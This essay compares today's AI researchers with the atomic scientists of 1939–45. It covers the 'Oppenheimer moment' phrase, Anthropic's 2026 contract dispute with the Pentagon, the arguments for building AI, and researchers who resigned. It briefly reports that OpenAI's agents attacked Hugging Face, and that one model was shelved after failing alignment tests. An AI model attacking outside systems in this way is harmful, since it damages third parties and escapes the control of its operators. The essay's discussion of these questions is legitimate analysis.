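Rhodes's book mostly reached people already interested in the bomb or in AI. A phrase used by Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer*, spread the comparison much further. In July 2023, a few days before the film's release, he spoke at a New York panel on the anniversary of the Trinity test. He said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this as their 'Oppenheimer moment'" and were asking what scientists owe the world when a new technology may have unintended consequences. The moderator asked whether people in Silicon Valley really discussed this. "I mean, they say that they do," Nolan replied, unable to suppress a chuckle, according to Den of Geek's *Christopher Nolan*.

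Nolan's remark is thin evidence about AI researchers, because he named none of them and had a film to promote. Kevin Roose did hear Anthropic employees compare themselves to Oppenheimer that summer, so Nolan was probably describing something real, but it is unclear how many researchers used the phrase before he did. Reporters also disagree slightly about whether he said researchers were looking to "history", which would include Franck and Szilard, or to "his story", meaning Oppenheimer's. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* has "looking to history", while Den of Geek has "his story". Nolan repeated the remark on the radio in August, and the version in Michigan Public's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world* (2023) also has "his story".

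Nolan wanted Silicon Valley to learn accountability from the film. He feared that AI would end up in charge of nuclear weapons while the people who programmed and deployed it treated it as a separate being, responsible for its own actions.

### Before the deed, after it, or when the state takes over

In April 2024 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, opened a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little human oversight. He called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and warned that the "preventative window" was closing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*. About 1,000 people from more than 140 countries attended. The closing summary repeated the phrase, and a final statement called for an international legal instrument, as Dawn's *Vienna conference urges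 regulation of AI weapons* reported. Schallenberg used the phrase to mean the time before the harm is done, when governments have to act to prevent it.

Oppenheimer is an odd namesake for this meaning. In June 1945, when he had the chance to speak up before the bomb was used, he helped to reject a demonstration of it. Schallenberg's meaning better fits James Franck, whose committee urged a demonstration that same month, though few people would have recognized the reference.

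Other people use the phrase for remorse. *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* (Gardels, 2023) discusses Altman, who had wondered aloud whether he had done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. Hinton had left Google that May, saying that part of him regretted his life's work. Oppenheimer told Truman that he had blood on his hands after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Altman and Hinton, by contrast, expressed regret about harm that they mostly expected in the future.

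Gardels also described "the other Oppenheimer moment", when the state turns on the scientist. Oppenheimer, who favoured working with other countries to control nuclear weapons, lost his security clearance. Gardels feared the same would happen to Altman, who had just told AI scientists in Beijing that controlling advanced systems would need the best minds from around the world. In 2026, however, Altman's company signed a contract with the Pentagon, which declared Amodei's company a security risk even though Amodei had long argued for keeping advanced chips from China.

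These meanings call for different behaviour. A researcher who thinks the deed is still ahead has reason to press for a treaty or hold back a model. One who thinks it has already happened can resign and warn people, as Hinton did, or try to limit the damage. Anyone who expects the state to take over the technology should try to settle the terms while they still have bargaining power. The physicists never had much, because the army owned their work from the beginning. AI companies own their models, so the third meaning is more important for them than it was for Oppenheimer.

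The phrase can also mean very little. In July 2026 the technology site TechRadar made Nolan's three-year-old remark its quote of the day. The headline of *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) described the remark as "putting into perspective the scale of change AI will bring". That description could also apply to electricity, and it doesn't imply that anyone should feel guilty or do anything.

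### "Technically sweet"

Hinton echoed Oppenheimer for years before he left Google in 2023. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he kept working on AI if he feared how governments would use it. According to The New Yorker, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he resigned, The New York Times reported that he had stopped answering such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, who had said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

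Oppenheimer used the expression "technically sweet" at his security hearing in 1954, while explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. He testified that the design was poor when his committee advised against it, but that the later one by Teller and Ulam was so good that nobody could argue with it on technical grounds. He added that scientists argue about what to do with such a thing only after they have succeeded in making it, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He was describing how a good design had overcome his objections to a weapon, which does little to justify building one, and Hinton seems to have used the expression as a candid admission rather than a defence.

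In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper objects that the remark isn't true of all scientists. Lise Meitner, who helped to explain fission, refused to join the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in 1944 when it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Cooper, who studies the mathematics of neural networks, became uneasy about the work and asked the director of the Institute for Advanced Study for advice. The director suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life. After reading three biographies, Cooper was sure only of not wanting a life like Oppenheimer's.

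Meitner and Rotblat show that a scientist could say no, but Oppenheimer's account may still describe most of his colleagues. Rotblat agreed with him about how this happens, comparing the work to an addiction in which people produce the gadget first and "find some justification" afterwards.

### The dissenters in the film

Cooper also thinks that making a film about Oppenheimer, rather than another scientist of that time, shows today's researchers what society values. Nolan does give the Chicago dissenters a few minutes. Szilard and a younger Chicago physicist, David Hill, try to get Oppenheimer to sign the petition, and he brushes them off. When Teller asks about it at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer answers that building the bomb gives scientists no more right than anyone else to decide how to use it. Hill returns near the end to testify in 1959 against Lewis Strauss, the official who had engineered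 Oppenheimer's downfall. Hill is the film's most memorable Chicago scientist, but he matters to the plot mainly for what he does for Oppenheimer.

The film *Oppenheimer* leaves out James Franck and his report, the poll of the Chicago laboratory, the younger scientists who defeated the May–Johnson bill, and Joseph Rotblat. A viewer could easily conclude that opposition before Hiroshima amounted to Leo Szilard's petition and some private misgivings at Los Alamos. *AI researchers' challenges* notes that many of the scientists in the film have misgivings at first, then put them aside in order to join.

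Nolan's method explains much of this. He wrote the script in the first person and filmed most of it from Oppenheimer's point of view, which made it hard to include what happened in Chicago while Oppenheimer was in New Mexico. In an interview with Mecklin (2023) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said he wanted to get back to basics by "stripping away policy statements, philosophy, the geopolitical situation". The Franck Report is almost entirely policy and geopolitics. Nolan was drawn to the subject by the moment when the Los Alamos physicists could not completely rule out that the Trinity test would set fire to the atmosphere, which he considered the most dramatic situation in history. He also said that he doesn't make films to send a message, and it would be unfair to blame him for leaving out the Franck committee. His selection becomes a problem when people treat it as a guide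 to what a worried scientist can do.

The *Bulletin* published a corrective on 10 March 2024, the day the film won the Academy Award for best picture. In "Not just Oppenheimer", von Hippel, a physicist who has worked on arms control for decades, described other scientists who tried to change nuclear policy and identified those who succeeded. Bohr and Franck failed, but the chemist Linus Pauling did better. In 1957 he and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a Senate subcommittee later questioned him about Communist influence. In the Soviet Union Andrei Sakharov, a designer of its hydrogen bomb, told Nikita Khrushchev in person that most of the planned tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened. Two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments banned all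 but underground tests.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, had a similar success with missile defence. The Johnson administration planned to station nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Bethe and Richard Garwin, both government advisers, published an article explaining how an attacker could use decoys to get past the system. The article gave members of Congress who were already hearing from furious residents a technical case against the plan. The programme survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences.

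The successful scientists von Hippel describes took on one test programme or weapons system and spent years on it, with no single defining moment. They got their way when something else, such as a crisis or opposition in the suburbs, had made politicians willing to listen. An AI researcher who wants to change policy could learn more from Bethe's article than from Oppenheimer's visit to Truman.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

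In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose by contract some of the restrictions that the Vienna conference had wanted governments to set by treaty. It was the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where the military used them for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Its terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

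In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it remove its limits on use. He pointed out that officials were treating the company as a danger while also treating its model as essential.

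He had different reasons for the two limits. He thought AI-driven mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy, even where it was legal because the law had not caught up. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He did not object in principle to autonomous weapons, which he said might be critical to national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

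Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Employees of OpenAI and Google had supported Anthropic's limits in the letter "We Will Not Be Divided". Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, and Anthropic sued.

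### Two bombs with conditions attached

On 16 March the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published "AI's Oppenheimer Moment", the essay in which Torenberg imagines Oppenheimer as head of a private arms company, the McBombalds Corporation, that will sell Truman atomic bombs only with restrictions. His argument has four premises:

1. AI is a weapon on the scale of the atomic bomb. Torenberg doesn't argue for this himself but takes it from Amodei.
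2. Once somebody has built such a weapon, the only question left is whom to trust with its military use.
3. A company that restricts the government's use of the weapon, while keeping unrestricted access for itself, has put itself in charge.
4. The US government should be in charge until somebody explains why anyone else deserves to be.

Torenberg concludes that the country should not let the company extract concessions, though he admits that the right answer to his thought experiment is not obvious and that the government will not always be the best steward. He gets the second premise partly from the film, in which everything after Trinity seems inevitable. He writes that he did not leave the film thinking that the great tragedy had been letting Truman have the bomb.

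Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had made a blunter argument two weeks earlier. He wrote that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). Thompson is predicting how powerful states behave, and he could be right even if the state were in the wrong. Torenberg's argument also requires that the government ought to win. Andreessen Horowitz also republished an interview with Thompson about the dispute (a16z, *Ben Thompson*).

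The firm, which published the essay, stood to gain if the Pentagon took its business away from Anthropic. It has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which compete with Anthropic for government work, and in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. These investments don't make Torenberg's argument wrong, but he does not mention them in it. A standard notice under the essay links to a list of the firm's investments and attributes the views to the individual writer.

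### Replies to the thought experiment

Torenberg writes that if Amodei is right, he "has access to such a weapon right now". But Amodei had just told the Pentagon that his models were too unreliable to choose targets, which would be odd if he thought he already had a superweapon. His comparisons with nuclear weapons are mostly about where AI is heading. Torenberg could fairly answer that AI reached that point quickly, since within weeks Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model because of its hacking ability.

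The imaginary company's conditions are also much harsher than Anthropic's. Oppenheimer refuses to let Truman bomb any city, just after Torenberg has reminded his readers of Okinawa and the coming invasion of Japan. Anthropic's terms would have left Truman free to bomb Japan. In a fairer version, McBombalds would sell its bombs on the condition that the army not use them on Americans or let a machine decide where to drop them, and few people would find that outrageous.

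But this doesn't settle Torenberg's question about who decides. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", yet he refused to support some surveillance that he conceded was legal. In effect, an unelected executive was filling a gap that Congress had left. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, replies that people can care about both who makes a decision and what it leads to. When these conflict, he thinks weighing them against each other is clear thinking rather than hypocrisy. He is right, but Amodei's side still has to argue that domestic surveillance would be bad enough to outweigh the government's better claim to decide. That is much easier to argue about domestic surveillance than about an ordinary military operation, and Amodei said he had never objected to one of those.

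The government could have declined to buy from Anthropic, but Torenberg treats its only options as accepting the company's conditions or overriding them. Unlike Truman, who had nowhere else to get an atomic bomb, Hegseth had several suppliers, and Amodei promised to help the department move to another one. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. She said the government was free to stop using the company's products but seemed to be punishing it for public criticism, DW reported.

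His first premise also implies more than he wants. If AI is a weapon like the atomic bomb, the government should presumably control every company that builds it, including OpenAI and xAI, whatever their contracts say. The economist Noah Smith raises the question in the title of Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* In September, the business professor Scott Galloway (2026) asked in *Oppenheimer, Inc* whether the country in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from a venture capital firm and start "selling nukes to the UAE and Procter & Gamble". On that view, AI investors such as Andreessen Horowitz would lose out first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would rather compare AI to industrialisation, according to a digest of his essay in Web Directions' *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Governments regulated explosives and poisons in the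 industrial age without giving the army a claim on every factory.

The strongest case against Anthropic's position in court was about reliability and had nothing to do with atomic bombs. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. An army can reasonably worry about any tool that might refuse an order, whether or not the tool could destroy a city. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson answered that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law addressed.

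Judge Lin had agreed with Anthropic a month earlier, in its separate case against a designation under another law. She found no sign that the company would sabotage its model, and wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of it for its "arrogance". Her ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

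## Whether the comparison justifies building, warning or leaving

Amodei has identified with Szilard, and Torenberg's essay puts him in Oppenheimer's position. A researcher at a frontier lab who wants to act like an atomic scientist also has other examples to follow, and following one usually means rejecting another.

### What the physicists did

Szilard asked for atomic research in 1939 and petitioned for limits on the bomb in 1945. Oppenheimer built the weapon and advised the government on its use. Joseph Rotblat joined the bomb project and left before it finished. Lise Meitner, in exile in Sweden, refused to join. Scientific American quotes her as saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

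In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) sorted several participants in the Manhattan Project by their moral reasoning, in sketches he called caricatures. He gave the remarks before a private screening of the film, to an audience that included many people who work on AI. Nielsen has worked on AI himself and once worked at Los Alamos, though not on weapons.

Nielsen believes Fuchs and Hall were trying to do the right thing and risked their lives for it, but made a terrible error of judgment. He takes them as a warning that caring and courage are not enough. Before committing himself, Robert Wilson, who recruited Richard Feynman to the project, thought hard about what German physicists and industry could do. When Germany surrendered, Wilson half-heartedly considered leaving, but he stayed until the bombings and later regretted staying. Nielsen suspects that Oppenheimer combined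 a real fear of the Nazis with personal ambition, and thinks Oppenheimer's later remarks about sweet technical problems sound like self-justification. Nielsen's sketch of Rotblat is the most admiring of the four.

Nielsen approves of some of these people and not others, and good intentions don't explain the difference. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly of the bomb. Bohr had a related worry and raised it with Roosevelt and Churchill, but Hall, at 19, went to Soviet intelligence. An AI researcher who followed Hall's example would send a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to a rival government. Presumably nobody who takes the atomic scientists as role models has that in mind.

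In Scientific American, the mathematician Y Cooper compared Rotblat to Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI, and Suchir Balaji, who resigned from OpenAI. Cooper compared Meitner to Meredith Whittaker, who in 2018 spoke for Google employees opposed to a Pentagon drone project. These comparisons are loose. Newton-Rex and Balaji objected to companies training models on copyrighted work without paying for it, which is very different from building a bomb. Whittaker protested from inside Google, whereas Meitner never joined the bomb project. Google's employees did get the company to drop the drone project, but neither Meitner's refusal nor Rotblat's departure stopped work on the bomb.

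### The argument for building

People who fear AI and build it anyway tend to rely on some version of this argument:

1. Somebody will build the technology whatever we do.
2. If careful people hold back, somebody worse will get it first.
3. Careful people should therefore build it.
4. Being on the inside, they can then steer how it is used.

Tallarita thinks several of the physicists' reasons in Rhodes's book sound "eerily similar" to what AI developers now say, including that the bomb was inevitable and that the enemy might build one. He also lists causes that nobody would offer as a justification. Governments wanted the bomb as a mark of national power, and people who understood the danger could not quite believe in it. Tallarita admits to the same disbelief about AI. He read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about the risk for years, yet it has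 not meaningfully affected his own life choices. If such disbelief is common at the labs, their staff may be building AI for reasons that have little to do with the argument above.

To support the claim of inevitability, Tallarita quotes a foreword in which Rhodes denies that the scientists could have hidden some "evil machinery" from the politicians and generals. Rhodes says they had only a new insight into how the world works. This is true of fission, but a bomb also needed enormous factories, which a government had to decide to build.

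Tallarita writes that asking whether to build the technology is pointless if it is inevitable, but people can still affect when it arrives and who controls it. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield finds it plausible that the physicists' lobbying and labour brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. He speculates that without them it might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when governments would have had a better chance of agreeing on controls. A decade may be too long, since the Soviet Union soon built its own bomb, though it did so with the help of stolen designs. But even a short delay would have meant that the first bomb arrived in peacetime, when there was no war to end by using it.

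James Chadwick believed that the bomb was inevitable and went on working on it, but the belief did not put his mind at rest. In 1969 he said that he had started taking sleeping pills in 1941 and didn't think he had missed a night since.

### The race with Germany

The fear that Hitler would get the bomb first was sincere, and personal for refugees such as Szilard, but it was mistaken. German officials decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons: they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war; they needed the workers and materials for other weapons; and Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The United States spent nearly all of the Manhattan Project's money after that date.

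Belfield thinks the physicists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. One reader still accused him of hindsight, arguing that the scientists had made the right decision under uncertainty, since a murderous regime might have got the bomb first. Belfield replied that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 or 1943, and that when it came in 1944, it did not stop the project. The second point does more damage to the argument for building, because someone who builds a weapon only because a rival is building it ought to stop when the rival drops out.

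Belfield tells a similar story about Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. In the late 1950s Ellsberg and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 a secret estimate put the number at four, against about forty American ones, and the United States kept building more. Belfield was struck by how much RAND in those years resembled the AI safety community of 2022. RAND's staff worked long hours and believed they understood the danger better than the public or the president. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

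Another reader objected that two mistaken races are not a pattern, and that Belfield had said little about cases where a rival was underestimated, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need ten years to build a bomb. Belfield accepted this, saying he had wanted to give machine learning researchers a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to count how often such fears turn out to be wrong. So the essay is a good reason to check whether a rival is real, but it doesn't make it likely that the rival is imaginary.

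### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat worked with Chadwick in Liverpool before he went to Los Alamos. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he explained that he had persuaded himself to work on the bomb by reasoning that the only way to stop Germany from using one was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would use it, even against the Germans.

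Rotblat came to doubt this reasoning at Los Alamos in 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled a dinner that March at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing 41 years later and did not vouch for the exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. Rotblat also saw how slowly the work was going and concluded that if the Americans needed this long, he had no reason to fear that the Germans would be first.

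Rotblat still stayed for most of the year because he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, as he explained in a statement reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in the file, and the chief conceded that it was worthless. But the chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Belfield quotes Ellsberg as saying that the authorities also threatened Rotblat with deportation. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

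In *Retrospective*, an obituary for *Science*, Holdren called Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat had asked colleagues why they stayed, and the most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to speak up once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

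It isn't certain how many of the other atomic scientists knew what Rotblat knew. Wilkie and Connor, who interviewed him after he won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, wrote that the others also knew Germany could never have the bomb. Some may not have known this in the winter of 1944, since secrecy kept intelligence reports from most of the staff. But by 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, they all knew that Germany had surrendered, and there was no wave of resignations. By then they had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was a serious reason, though nobody thought Japan was about to build an atomic bomb.

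Rotblat did not expect his departure to make a difference to the project, and it didn't. Nielsen nevertheless uses his example to argue against the view that taking part in something must be acceptable if one person's refusal can't change the outcome. Rotblat went on to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear arms control, and both Robert McNamara and Mikhail Gorbachev said the conferences had helped reduce the danger. Nielsen thinks Rotblat's private moral decision to leave in 1944 eventually led to Pugwash.

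The example supports him only in part. At Pugwash, Rotblat met former colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos after he left. Hans Bethe, who also stayed, later did a great deal to limit missile defences. So a physicist could work on the bomb until August 1945 and then do useful work on arms control. Leaving still mattered, because Rotblat had joined for a stated reason and left when that reason disappeared. He was modest about this, writing forty years later that he could not guarantee he would not "behave in the same way" if a similar situation arose.

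### Rivals who publish their models

The frontier labs are unlikely to repeat Szilard's mistake about one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their models and publish test scores, and several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. A researcher who thinks a competitor is close behind can try its product. American physicists in 1942 had no way to measure how far Heisenberg had got.

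Public models and test scores don't show everything, though, because companies keep some of their strongest systems private, as Anthropic did with Mythos. An American engineer also can't tell from a Chinese model or its scores whether the Chinese government wants to automate AI research whatever the consequences or would accept limits if the United States did. Belfield suggested watching where the computing power is, what governments spend and whether leading researchers stop publishing. In 1942 Georgi Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission, and concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb.

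Better information does not always make a race safer. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) mathematically models competitors who must trade safety against speed, with the risk of a disaster that would hurt all of them. It compares races in which competitors' capabilities are unknown, private or public. Making capabilities public could plausibly make a race safer or more dangerous, because a company that discovers it is far ahead can take more care, while one that finds itself level with a rival has a stronger reason to neglect safety.

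The labs could also be wrong to race even if they are right that a race is under way. Stalin began his bomb programme because of intelligence about the American and British one, so the Manhattan Project helped to create a Soviet rival while its scientists were worrying about Germany. AI companies that speed up because their competitors are speeding up may likewise be driving each other to go faster. In 2022 Belfield described a possible national sprint costing about $84 billion a year. American technology companies now spend several times that on data centres, though no government has decided on a sprint.

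### Do careful builders stay careful?

The argument for building assumes that careful people will remain careful under competition. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). *The AI Race*, an essay on an anonymous website, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". There is a case for his position, because if only the most cautious company pauses, the others set the pace. But Anthropic's reason for being in the race was that it would behave better than its rivals, and competition with them led it to promise less.

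Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one, though at most one can be right. In an open letter of October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that each American lab believes it must beat the others because it alone would use the technology morally.

Careful experts can also get things badly wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, a talk about superintelligence, that the bomb's designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They understood their weapon much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

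The comparison also gives little support to the claim that insiders can steer the technology. The Chicago scientists failed to steer the use of the bomb in 1945. Belfield pointed out that Oppenheimer, Fermi and other opponents of the hydrogen bomb continued to take part in the programme after Truman overruled them. Ellsberg believed that only his own father, who designed factories, had left the programme because of the hydrogen bomb, and his father kept his reason to himself.

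*Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a more comfortable kind of insider, the American experts described in historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same title. During the Cold War, these experts advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. Wilson calls their position a "doctrine of development without deployment". They had some influence, but their income depended on continued development. An AI company that asks the world to slow down while it trains its next model has a similar conflict of interest. But its executives own what they build and can refuse a customer, which none of the physicists could do.

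### Those who left in 2026

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation note, which is mostly an answer to the argument for building AI and doesn't mention the bomb or anyone who built it. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it, he wrote, but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and urged researchers not to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He was optimistic that governments and companies could coordinate, and thought American labs were more likely to agree to slow down together after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving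 models' capabilities.

He gave up shares in Anthropic to say this. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before he would have received them, after four months at the company rather than the six weeks that Ian Bremmer supposed. He still owns a stake in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping to justify pushing ahead.

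Journalists made the atomic comparison for Coxon. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) opens with Oppenheimer watching the Trinity test and likens his horror to Coxon's. Rotblat would have been a better choice, because Oppenheimer ran a laboratory and saw the work through to the end. But Rotblat left because he had learned that there was no race, while Coxon left even though he thought the race was real. Rotblat also had to keep quiet about his reasons, whereas Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day. In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, the programmer Antonin (2026) compared Coxon to the employee who exposed Facebook's internal research in 2021. That comparison is less grand but in some ways closer, since both worked for private companies and went straight to the public.

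Philbrick noted that an Anthropic safety researcher had quit earlier in the year with a warning that the "world is in peril". In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to put too little effort into safety, so he wanted to work on holding them to account. A physicist in 1944 could not have done the same, because nobody outside the Manhattan Project had the job of inspecting it.

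Bengio does invoke the bomb in his letter of 8 October (Bengio 2026, *Bengio*), where he asked those at the labs who put safety first to leave. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, and many people at the labs trained under him or on his research. He wrote that a race "neither side would step out of first" had undone the Baruch Plan of 1946. This makes the two sides' positions sound more alike than they were, because the United States already had the bomb and proposed to keep it until controls were in place. The example also concerns governments, so it supports Bengio's call for an international agreement better than it supports resigning.

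Bengio's case for resigning comes mostly from his own life. He describes decades of motivated reasoning, in which he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. This is close to Rotblat's description of colleagues who put off the moral question until after the test. Bengio also offers people somewhere to go. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore asking people to leave one AI laboratory for another, whereas Rotblat gave up weapons work for medical physics. Bengio would reply that LawZero has no shareholders and is not racing to build the same thing. Even so, readers should take into account that the letter is partly a recruiting appeal.

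### Those who stayed

Some people who stayed at Anthropic agree with much of what Coxon said. In a post that Antonin quotes, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but admitted it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He then published what the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, called a plan to keep building. Neither man mentioned the atomic scientists in these remarks.

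Hubinger can say in public that his employer's work may kill everyone and go back to the office the next day, which hardly anyone at Los Alamos could have done. The physicists who told Rotblat they would speak up later were working under wartime secrecy, so they had some excuse for waiting. An AI lab employee who stays silent now has less of an excuse, although speaking up still carries a career risk.

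Some people have better reasons for staying than others. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, about an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which colleagues accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Nielsen met a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. Asked why they worked there, the person answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This may have been a joke, since someone that senior could presumably afford a house by doing something else. Even if it was serious, it is not an argument for building, and Rotblat would have grouped the person with his colleagues who worried about their careers.

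The better reasons are about particular jobs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he left a foundation that funds work on AI risk and went to Anthropic to help design the character and principles of its model, Claude. If a company is going to train a powerful model whatever he does, it matters who decides how that model should behave, and he can help decide that only from inside the company. This argument from inevitability is more modest than the physicists' because it justifies his work on the model but not the company's decision to train it. It would not justify the work of a colleague who works on making the next model more capable.

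Bengio concedes that insiders have access to far more information and resources than the public. But he objects that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their company's wish to ship the next model. The evidence is mixed. A few days before his letter appeared, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in the company's own alignment tests, which people inside the company had to run. But OpenAI released a successor in November.

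## What the self-image leads scenario writers to emphasize

Coxon put his warning into a resignation note. Two people who left OpenAI in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote accounts of how the next few years might go, and these became the best-known AI scenarios. If writers like them see AI researchers as atomic scientists, their plots should resemble the story of the bomb between 1938 and 1945. Hatz notes that studies of those years already treat them as an implicit analogy for the present, when researchers expect much more powerful systems soon. One would look for six features:

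- A few insiders understand first, as Szilard did.
- One project leads, as the Manhattan Project did.
- One rival state is racing to get there, as the physicists thought Germany was.
- Everything changes after a threshold, as it did after the Trinity test and Hiroshima.
- The state takes over the work, as the US Army did in 1942.
- An insider with a troubled conscience writes or leaks a document that matters, as Szilard hoped his petition would.

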